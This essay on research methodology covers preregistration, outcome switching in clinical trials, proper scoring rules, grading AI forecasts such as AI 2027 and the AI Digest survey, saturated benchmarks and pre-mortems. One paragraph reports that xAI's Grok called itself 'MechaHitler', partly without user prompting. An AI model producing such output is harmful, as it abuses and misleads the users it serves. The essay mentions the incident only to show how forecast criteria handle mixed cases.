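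That is plausible, but Watt helped found the registry, and only 38 of its 53 confirmatory studies had posted results. A rate of 16 per cent is about three times what chance alone should produce at the usual significance threshold. Wiseman and Watt mention flaws that a plan would not remove, including poor randomisation and "sensory leakage", in which participants pick up the answer by ordinary means.

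### Who chooses to preregister

These researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister, so those who did may differ from those who did not. They may be more careful, and careful researchers would probably do less p-hacking even without a plan. They may also submit their more doubtful hypotheses as registered reports, because a journal's promise to publish regardless of the result is most useful to a researcher who expects a negative one. Either kind of self-selection could account for part of the gap between 44 and 96 per cent.

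Self-selection less easily explains the result from van den Akker and colleagues. If preregistration both attracts careful researchers and restrains them, both effects should lower the share of positive results, but the share was the same in preregistered and non-preregistered studies. A defender of preregistration would have to argue that careful researchers also test hypotheses that are more often true. Larger samples could also raise the share, because they make real effects easier to detect, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

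The way researchers collect their samples can also introduce selection. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised a study that compared preregistrations from two platforms. Most of those from one platform had come through a competition that favoured informative plans, whereas those from the other came from regularly published papers. The study's readers learned that there were two sources, but not that one had been selected for the quality the study measured. The problem was also missing from the study's own preregistration, which was more than 6,000 words long.

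### Registration with and without a plan

The American Economic Association's registry lets researchers attach an analysis plan but does not require one, so registration can be studied separately from planning. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 with a plan and 39 without.

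To detect p-hacking, they looked at results close to the threshold for significance, which is a test statistic of 1.96 at the usual 5 per cent level. Without p-hacking or publication bias, results just above 1.96 should be about as common as results just below it. A surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or that journals rejected results that fell short. The main comparison used statistics between 1.46 and 2.46. In that range, the share above 1.96 was about 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in other trials, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .449).

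Among preregistered trials, the share of results that barely reached statistical significance was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with an analysis plan than in those without one. This difference was statistically significant in four of five versions of the analysis. Publication bias also seemed weaker in trials with a plan. By one estimate, their significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as their non-significant ones, compared with 2.09 times for trials that had only a registration.

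The evidence that plans work and bare registration does not is fairly weak. Brodeur and colleagues did not plan this part of the analysis in advance and call it exploratory. There was no difference at the 10 per cent significance threshold. More importantly, trials with a plan did not have significantly fewer results that only just reached significance than trials with no registration at all. The gap may therefore exist because the 39 trials registered without a plan were unusually bad, rather than because the 44 with a plan were unusually good. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that selection could be responsible. They also point out that randomised trials in economics show relatively little p-hacking, which leaves less for a plan to prevent.

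Their definitions were also broad. A trial counted as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began. Any attached write-up counted as a plan. When Brodeur and colleagues looked at wording instead, they found no evidence that specific registrations went with less p-hacking at the 5 per cent threshold than vague ones. This is some evidence against the view that detail is what matters, although the numbers are small.

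Many authors did not report what they had registered. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not describe. The main estimates covered only registered outcomes in 40 articles, only unregistered outcomes in eight, and both in 35. Unregistered outcomes can be valuable, but readers need to know which they are, and economics journals generally did not require authors to identify them.

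### How complete a plan should be

Economists have taken up preregistration quickly without agreeing on what it should contain. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, searched 19 leading journals and found seven papers with a preregistered experiment in 2017 and 179 or 190 in 2023 (they give both figures). They also surveyed 519 researchers, of whom 86 per cent had preregistered at least one study. Most agreed that a preregistration should state clear hypotheses and how much data the researchers will collect, but respondents were split on how comprehensive it should be. More than three-quarters wanted professional associations to issue guidelines, but fewer than a quarter wanted preregistration to be compulsory.

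The respondents placed more trust in significant results from preregistered tests. Given what Brodeur and colleagues found, the respondents should reserve that extra trust for tests whose plan someone has read. About 70 per cent said they check the preregistration at least some of the time when they review a paper, but they disagreed about who is responsible for checking.

Preregistration has limits even when researchers follow their plans exactly. Maziarz accepts that it makes p-hacking harder, but argues that it neither changes scientists' incentives nor makes their results less fragile. A fragile result disappears under a different but equally reasonable analysis. For example, a team might have two defensible ways of handling missing data. Choosing one in advance stops the team from picking whichever gives the better result, but readers still won't know whether the other method would have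 given the opposite answer. To show that, the team would need to register both methods and report both results.

### A retracted paper about rigour

In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues claimed in the title of a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that high replicability "is achievable". Four laboratories had made new discoveries in social and behavioural science using large samples, preregistration, confirmatory tests and open methods, then repeated one another's experiments. According to Spiegeloog, a magazine in Amsterdam, the project covered 16 discoveries. The effect was significant and in the expected direction in 86 per cent of the replications, and the effects were on average 97 per cent as large as the originals. The Center for Open Science, whose director co-wrote the paper, presented it as evidence that these practices are associated with high replicability.

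The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Its reasons included misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, outcomes and analyses chosen "with knowledge of the data", and a failure to preregister the measures and analyses behind the title's claim. The paper had described those analyses as preregistered. The notice appears in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a blog post by a computer scientist whom the journal had asked to review the case.

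In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the critique that led to the investigation, Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that replicability was not the project's original outcome. The researchers had set out to study whether merely investigating a phenomenon affects it, as part of work on the "decline effect", in which findings weaken as scientists keep testing them. So the project had registrations, but they did not cover the question the published paper claimed to answer.

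Jessica also found that the paper used "original discoveries" inconsistently, sometimes for effects from pilot studies and sometimes for effects from the confirmatory studies that followed, which affected the denominator of the replication rate. The paper stated that the pilots were also preregistered, but she could find only a handful of those preregistrations. Reviewers had asked about the pilots before the paper was published.

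A commenter on the post objected that many published papers have similar faults and are never retracted. Jessica agreed that this one had received unusual scrutiny. That scrutiny worked only because the project's files were public, so outsiders could compare the plans with the article. The retraction is a good reason to check the registered plan before trusting that a study was "preregistered", though it is a weak argument against registering plans.

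### Choosing the criteria before seeing the candidates

People also change their standards when no statistics are involved. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to judge male and female applicants for jobs such as police chief. Participants considered street experience more important to the job if the man had it, and education more important if he had that, but they did not overrate his qualifications. When participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared. The applicants were invented, so the experiments are better evidence of how people change criteria than of how much a commitment would help a real employer.

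A forecaster can make the same kind of commitment through her resolution criteria. If she gives an AI system a 20 per cent chance of passing a professional exam by December, the criteria should specify the exam, the pass mark, whether the system may search the web, how many attempts it gets, and whether an unreleased model counts. They should also name the person or source that decides, and explain what happens if the examiners change or cancel the exam. If she leaves out the number of attempts, she can decide after seeing the results whether a pass on the third attempt counts, much as a team that registers only "health outcomes" can choose later which outcome to report.

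### Scoring probabilities

After the resolution criteria settle what happened, judging how good a forecast of 20 per cent was still requires a scoring rule. The rule should be proper, which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she believes.

The Brier score, which squares the forecast's error, is proper. If a forecaster believes that the probability is *p* and states *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and her forecast doesn't affect it. The second term is a penalty for misstating her belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

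The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so again lower is better. If she gives the system a 20 per cent chance of passing, she scores −ln(0.2), or 1.61, if it passes and −ln(0.8), or 0.22, if it fails.

A simpler rule would be to take the distance between the forecast and the outcome without squaring it, but this rewards exaggeration. The table gives her expected scores under each rule if she believes the probability is 20 per cent.

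| What she states | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | Infinite | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

She does best by stating 20 per cent under the first two rules and 0 per cent under the third.

Even the choice between two proper rules can decide who wins. Suppose Ann gave each of ten events a 1 per cent chance, Bea gave each 25 per cent, and one of them happened. Ann has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.098 to Bea's 0.113, but Bea has the better average logarithmic score, 0.40 to Ann's 0.47. Ann does worse on the logarithmic score because she nearly ruled out something that happened. If she had given that event no chance at all, her logarithmic score would have been infinite, whereas the Brier score for a single forecast can never exceed 1. Someone who worries mainly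 about rare disasters has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, but anyone who chooses between the two rules after seeing the results can also choose the winner.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate coding and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. It follows a single path, with figures for quantities such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. It doesn't attach probabilities to these figures, so they can't be graded with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. Its authors instead estimated how fast the world was moving along the path. A pace of 1 means progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

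Eli, who co-wrote the scenario, published the first results in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Some predictions did well, such as the forecast that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, when it reached about $20 billion. Others did not, including the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

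The scenario had no fixed rule for combining such results, and the answer depends on the method. Averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories gave progress of 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

Eli prefers the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives that subject almost half the weight, and the authors think it is less central than measures of what AI systems can do. Growth in computing power was also mostly on schedule, so the extra weight raises the average. This reason is sensible, and it is hard to suspect the authors of choosing it to improve their score, since it led them to the less flattering figure. But someone who thinks computing power drives everything else could defend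 84 per cent just as sincerely. The authors could have avoided the question by publishing the weights with the scenario.

The choice between the two ways of averaging the fifteen results matters because the authors use the pace to revise their forecasts. They calculate that at 65 per cent, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. (Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they move this to mid-2028 to mid-2030.) Stretching the calendar from April 2025 in the same way but at 84 per cent would move the transition to roughly spring 2027 to mid-2028, with superintelligence arriving about a year earlier than at 65 per cent.

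Coding time horizons raise a different problem, because it is unclear what the forecast was. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a person would need to do them. By February, this length was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph the authors originally shared, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed.

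Eli reports both figures and discloses the error, so readers can choose between them, probably according to what they want to know. For judging how well the published forecast served its readers, 0.66 is the better figure because the graph is what they saw, while 1.04 is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model's assumptions. Depositing the code and the numbers behind the graph in April 2025, with a note on which would count if they disagreed, would have settled in advance which figure to use. It might also have revealed the error sooner.

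The starting point for measuring progress can also change. The scenario included estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research. After publishing it, the authors concluded that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to that original figure. Measured against the original figure, there had been hardly any progress, although they believe that AI became considerably more useful over the year.

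One of the scenario's verbal predictions was that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users. A footnote excluded cases in which a user had prompted the behaviour. Then Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because users encouraged it and partly without prompting. The footnote had no rule for mixed cases like this. Eli lists the incident as a potential counterexample and leaves open how much it should count.

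### The second grading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Daniel, Eli and Brendan, graded the scenario again in August 2026. It put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. The rise since February may reflect faster AI progress, but the list of predictions had also changed. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it split the estimate of AI's effect on research into a public and an internal figure. Dropping the benchmark predictions would tend to raise the average because they had been among the worst performers, while dropping the computing predictions, which had mostly been on schedule, would tend to lower it. Measuring how much of the rise was real would require grading the same list on both dates.

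The authors' largest error was about how prominent AI had become in the public's mind, which they measured with a particular survey. The survey showed no increase, but they think AI is much more prominent than it was a year earlier, and wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, since a single survey question can easily miss a change, but a forecaster who was simply wrong would be inclined to think the same. The authors kept the failure in their results and stated their doubts beside it, so that readers can decide.

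They also clarified that their forecasts will from now on describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for delays such as government intervention, but the authors had not given this much thought, and some had assumed the opposite. The new definition is clearer but makes the forecasts harder to grade. If a milestone arrives late after governments have intervened, someone will have to judge whether the forecast was wrong or its condition failed. The resolution criteria would need to state how large an intervention cancels the forecast.

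The same update shows why it helps to fix the inputs to a forecast in advance, as well as the method of grading it. The forecasters now have three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on company revenue. Daniel became somewhat more confident because all three gave him basically the same date. But each method depends on parameters that he had to guess, so the agreement means much less if he already had a date in mind. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried to choose the parameters without looking at the results, though they disclose that Eli had seen the output of a simplified model before he set some of his. If each of them had deposited his parameters before running the models, outsiders would not have to take their word that the other parameters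 were chosen without seeing the results.

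## When a registered measure is changed or stops being useful

Even well-written resolution criteria can go out of date. Suppose the examiners announce in March that they are dropping the oral part of the forecaster's professional exam. If no AI system has sat the exam yet, she can amend her criteria by posting a dated note that only the written part will now count. But if she waits until a system passes the written part and fails the oral, and then writes as though only the written part had ever mattered, she has switched the outcome. She could also lose her measure through no choice of her own, if the examiners abolished the exam or every system started getting full marks.

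If a forecaster amends her registered measure before the results are known, she does little harm, because she cannot have picked the new rule for the result it would give. If she switches measures after seeing the results and doesn't disclose it, readers won't know that she had a second chance to be right by luck. If the measure becomes unavailable, she has done nothing dishonest, but it may be impossible to score her forecast.

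### How often trials switch outcomes

The best figures on switching come from medicine. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared a random sample of trial reports from 2011 to 2015 with what the investigators had first registered. Of 389 trials with a clear main outcome in the registry, 130 (33 per cent) had changed at least one main outcome. In 66 of these, the report left out a registered main outcome or did not label it as a main outcome, and in 40 it introduced a new one. Most of the rest measured the outcome at a different time. Another 170 trials could not be compared, mainly because the investigators had registered after the trial ended or had not stated a clear main outcome.

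Chen and colleagues found that trials that changed their main outcome reported effects 16 per cent larger on average than trials that did not. Investigators switching to whichever outcome looked best could explain this, but Chen and colleagues did not study why the outcomes were changed. When they left out trials comparing more than two groups, the difference shrank to 4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

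Switching was more common in trials of COVID-19 drugs. In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022) found a switched main outcome in 104 of the 212 trials for which they could compare the registry with the report. One trial, for instance, had registered patients' condition at day 7 but reported it at day 15. Doctors were learning about the disease very quickly, so many of these changes may have been sensible. But only 16 of the 104 reports justified the change, even though Kapp and colleagues counted any acknowledgement of it as a justification. Peer review hardly helped, as only one of 78 trials that appeared first as preprints and later in journals added an explanation between the two versions.

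*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a November 2026 review by Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, shows how much the estimates vary. One overview of 37 earlier surveys and reviews found rates of inconsistency from 14 to 100 per cent. A meta-analysis of 89 articles found that about a third of studies had changed their main outcome (confidence interval 29 to 37 per cent); for secondary outcomes, the interval was 50 to 75 per cent. Much of the variation comes from what researchers count. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found switches in 39 of 216 cancer drug trials, but classed 19 of the 39 as minor, such as a reworded outcome. The rate of switching was 14 per cent where investigators had registered before recruiting patients and 24 per cent where they had registered late, a difference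 that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06).

Prieto and colleagues stress that a mismatch does not prove that anyone was chasing a better result. However, they cite a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 assessable changes favoured a significant finding. Readers need to know when and why the investigators made a change to tell whether it was innocent or biased, and most reports omit this information.

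### What happened when outsiders complained

In late 2015 a team at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). They compared each report with the outcomes specified before the trial began, and wrote to the journal to get the record corrected whenever the two differed without explanation. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that asks authors to declare and explain any change of outcome after a trial starts, so the team counted a disclosed change as correct reporting.

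| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

On average, investigators added more than five unregistered outcomes to each report without disclosing that they were new. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter. The *BMJ* published its two letters as online comments and formally corrected one trial.

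Several editors defended the reports. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial to do this. Two journals said they lacked space for every registered outcome, although they had published unregistered ones. The editors of *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", since a plan can turn out to be wrong. That is true, but the letters had objected only to undisclosed changes.

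In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of trial authors. Some authors pointed out how hard trials are to run, and others said they had not meant to manipulate anything. A team that had tested drugs for resistant hypertension gave a better answer, saying it had published its analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, the team could not have chosen its outcomes by looking at the results, and its changes were closer to amendments than to switches. The article should still have declared them, because readers cannot tell whether an unexplained difference is harmless. The trial also had several conflicting sets of registered outcomes, so it was unclear which set counted as the plan.

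Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism, so a neutral reader might have classified some replies more kindly. But their factual claims seem reliable. They put their working online for anyone to dispute, and they know of two errors among 756 discrepancies. Forecasters can expect the same difficulty with their own records. An outsider can use a public record to find a switched measure but may have no power to correct it, and those who can correct it may not want to.

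### When it is right to depart from a plan

Nearly everyone who preregisters departs from the plan somewhere. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 27 preregistered psychology studies and found deviations in 25, and only one of those 25 studies disclosed them all. They argue that strictly following a plan that contains a methodological mistake makes the study worse, and they did not conclude that the researchers had cheated.

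Willroth and Atherton (2024) rank deviations by how necessary they are. Some are unavoidable, such as when a planned variable was never collected. Others clearly improve the study, such as when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. If a reviewer merely prefers another method, the researcher can usually keep the planned analysis as the main one and report the alternative alongside it. Arbitrary changes, such as switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test, are hard to justify because they make significance easier to reach without improving the study.

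Researchers disagree about how useful a preregistration remains once they allow deviations. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens judges a deviation by its effect on the severity of the test, which is roughly how likely the test was to show a false claim to be false. A deviation can raise severity as well as lower it. Rubin (2025) objects that deviations made in response to the data inflate the rate of false positives by an unknown amount. Suppose a researcher drops her planned test because the data look skewed. She can't calculate how often her procedure would give a false positive, because that depends on what she would have done with every other set of data she might have collected, which nobody knows.

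Rubin is right about improvised deviations, but the objection is much weaker if the researcher registers the condition for changing the plan. Willroth and Atherton recommend registering decision trees that specify, for example, which test to use if the data are skewed.

For the deviations that remain, they offer a table for authors to put in the article. Each row quotes the original wording, describes the change, and gives its type, reason, timing and likely effect on how readers should interpret the findings. In their worked example, a team had planned to divide participants' ages by ten but did not, which changed only the units of the results. A separate part of the table covers decisions not mentioned in the plan. Once the results are known, researchers should leave the registration unchanged and report any change in the article. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of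 attitudes to AI in facial surgery, promises a table of this kind and adds a useful item, the result of the originally planned analysis.

Many researchers fear that admitting a deviation will count against them. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45 per cent of those who had never preregistered worried about losing credibility this way, and 17 per cent of those who had preregistered said they had experienced it. The editors surveyed by Willroth and Atherton were more forgiving of disclosed deviations, rating them 3.3 on average, compared with 1.3 for undisclosed ones, on a scale from 1 (a very negative effect on their view of a paper) to 5 (a very positive one). The analysis included only 34 of the 170 editors contacted, and those 34 may have been unusually keen on preregistration.

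A forecaster could use almost the same table, but it is harder to establish whether she made a change before seeing the evidence. A blinded trial has a particular day when the investigators learn who received which treatment. Benchmark scores come out all year, so by September a forecaster amending her forecast for December has already seen most of the evidence. She should record the latest score alongside the amendment and have both versions of the forecast graded.

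### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Measures can change without forecasters deciding to amend them, and several did in a large forecasting survey. The website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that runs some of the survey's benchmarks, analysed the results with the organisers. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

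| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software bugs | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
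| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | Not resolved |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
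| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The later starting values include o3, an OpenAI model whose scores the organisers added some weeks after the survey opened.)

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on everything else. They did worst on revenue. Some also gave ranges they thought 80 per cent likely to contain the answer, but only 58 per cent of the revenue ranges did. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters expected companies to keep quiet about high Cybench scores, because these might suggest that the companies' models were good at cyberattacks.

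In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to track dangerous capabilities. The level that the persuasion question asked about no longer existed, so the organisers left the question unresolved. They could perhaps have argued for "no", since OpenAI never raised the level to high, but a forecaster who expected models to become more persuasive would reasonably have objected that dropping a category is not evidence about what the models can do. The other three risk questions had a milder form of the same weakness because they also depended on how OpenAI chose to classify its own models.

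Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3 per cent and corrected it to 72.6 per cent after publishing its analysis. The correction doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points, so the forecast was less accurate than the analysis described. OSWorld's maintainers also replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025 and kept editing the instructions afterwards, and a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. The starting score of 24.5 per cent and the final score therefore come from rather different versions of the test.

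The revenue question used an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion from the newer figure. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated baseline, and the same multiple of the newer figure would have been about $21.8 billion. Both forecasts would still have been far too low, because revenue grew nearly fivefold, so the old baseline explains only part of the forecasters' error.

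The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, but the amount of progress is less certain. The starting score of 24 per cent came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 18.7 per cent. The gain over the year was therefore about 17 points from OpenAI's starting score, or about 22 from Epoch AI's.

### Tests that everyone passes

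A measure can also stop being useful without being changed. Tier 4 is an especially difficult set of FrontierMath problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones.

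Tier 4 can still settle forecasts from 2025. Suppose that in July of that year Ann gave a 10 per cent chance, and Bea 70 per cent, to a model passing half the problems by the end of 2026. Bea was much closer, with a Brier score of 0.09 to Ann's 0.81. But if they now forecast whether the best model of 2027 will pass half the problems, both will say yes with near certainty, and their scores will be almost identical whatever they believe about AI. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would not help much, because the result might depend on a careless slip or a faulty question. And since AI systems have between them solved every problem in the set, solving those problems can't show that a future model can do something new.

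The highest score a model can reach may also be lower than 100 per cent. Analyses suggest that between 5 and 10 per cent of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved 87 per cent of the benchmark's questions. The median forecast of 88 per cent therefore required a single model to solve more questions than all of those models had combined. Some forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum. Anyone registering a forecast on a benchmark should first find out the highest attainable score, because no model can reach a threshold above it.

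### Preparing for a measure to fail

The most direct remedy is to name a substitute in advance. The forecaster could write that if the examiners cancel the exam she registered, the nearest equivalent exam in another country will count. She must also say what triggers the substitution, or she can declare the original measure broken whenever her forecast is going badly. A good trigger is something anybody can check, such as a notice of cancellation, or the best score passing 90 per cent before the forecast period begins.

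Similar measures can give very different answers. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 case study that reanalysed one trial using eight definitions of the same bleeding outcome. Depending on the definition, the odds of bleeding with the treatment were between 0.23 and 0.94 times the odds without it, so the apparent benefit ranged from large to almost none. Likewise, a pass mark of 60 per cent may be much harder to reach on one exam than on another. To use a fallback measure properly, the forecaster therefore has to give a separate probability for it, which is extra work on a measure she will probably never need. For some failures, a saved copy of the original test is enough. If the organisers had saved the OSWorld tasks as they were when the survey opened, they could have run the final test on most of them, but not on those that use live web data.

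A forecaster can instead attach several measures to one claim at the start, so that she can still grade the forecast if one measure fails. She then needs a rule for combining them. AI 2027 had no such rule when its authors graded their scenario. Several measures may also provide less information than they seem to. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall together with the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability. If so, five correct forecasts may amount to little more than one good guess about the pace of progress.

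An adjudicator can deal with events that no rule foresaw, such as a company abolishing a risk category. The main drawback is that adjudication takes time. Goldacre and colleagues had to compare written documents, which should be simpler than deciding what a forecaster meant, and a single trial could still take most of a working day. Forecasters also have to predict how the adjudicator will think, which adds uncertainty unrelated to AI. The adjudicator should have no stake in the answer. The five medical journals were asked to rule on complaints about their own articles, and two published none of the complaints.

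Voiding the question is the easiest remedy and avoids inventing an answer, but it can change how accurate a forecaster appears. On the three risk questions that did resolve, the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. If the persuasion question had resolved "no", the average would have been 0.233, which is better than that baseline; a "yes" would have made it 0.283. Voided questions may also differ from the rest, because a company that controls a measure might be more likely to drop it when the result would be embarrassing. Voiding is therefore best kept for questions that neither a fallback nor an adjudicator can settle. The record should still list each voided question, with the original forecast and the reason for voiding it, so that readers can see how many were voided and who removed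 the measure.

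## Pre-mortems: imagining that a plan has already failed

A forecaster can name a fallback measure only for a failure she has thought of. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem to help project teams think of more possible failures. The exercise is meant to improve the plan by drawing out objections that people would otherwise miss or keep to themselves. Unlike preregistration, it does not fix a prediction or a rule for judging results.

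### Klein's procedure

The steps below follow Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), with some details from a 2003 version that the National Weather Service summarises in *The Pre-Mortem*.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the 2003 version, the leader pretends to see the disaster in a crystal ball that doesn't show its cause.
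3. Everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention. The 2003 version allows three minutes.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until all the reasons are on a shared list.
5. The project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In the 2003 version, the team deals with its two or three greatest worries at once and leaves the rest for another meeting.
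6. The team rereads the list every three or four months to spot problems as they emerge.

Most teams already discuss what might go wrong, but Klein thinks people in such discussions still assume the plan will work, which limits what they look for. They may also stay silent about flaws they have noticed. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein let participants read the agenda and then asked for comments. She had noticed some oddities in the order of events, but nobody spoke. Klein himself describes a project to give military planners new algorithms. During a pre-mortem, a man who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster method they had been reluctant to mention.

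This kind of candour can conflict with keeping a written record, which preregistration requires. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the exercise for US defence strategies, but they have run it quietly, in a trusted group and "without a written record". They feared that opponents inside the government would use the list to attack the strategy, or that somebody would leak it.

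### The 30 per cent claim

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent, citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event if they imagined that it had certainly happened than if they considered that it might. They counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

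So the experiment does not support the word "correctly". Someone who would normally think of ten reasons might think of thirteen, but the extra three could be far-fetched. The stronger claim has spread anyway. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from a group of contractors at US nuclear sites, repeats it as an increase of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify risks.

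It is also unclear which part of the instruction helps. A team told that its project failed last year has to imagine a later date and treat the failure as certain, and the comparison Collins describes changed both together. Separating their effects would require a group asked to explain a failure that is certain but still in the future. If certainty alone were enough, a forecaster would not need to imagine a later date and could write "this forecast will be wrong" and explain why.

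### Lower confidence

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) lists the study's five conditions: a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique and a control. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Veinott and her colleagues attributed the results both to treating failure as certain and to focusing on the reasons for it.

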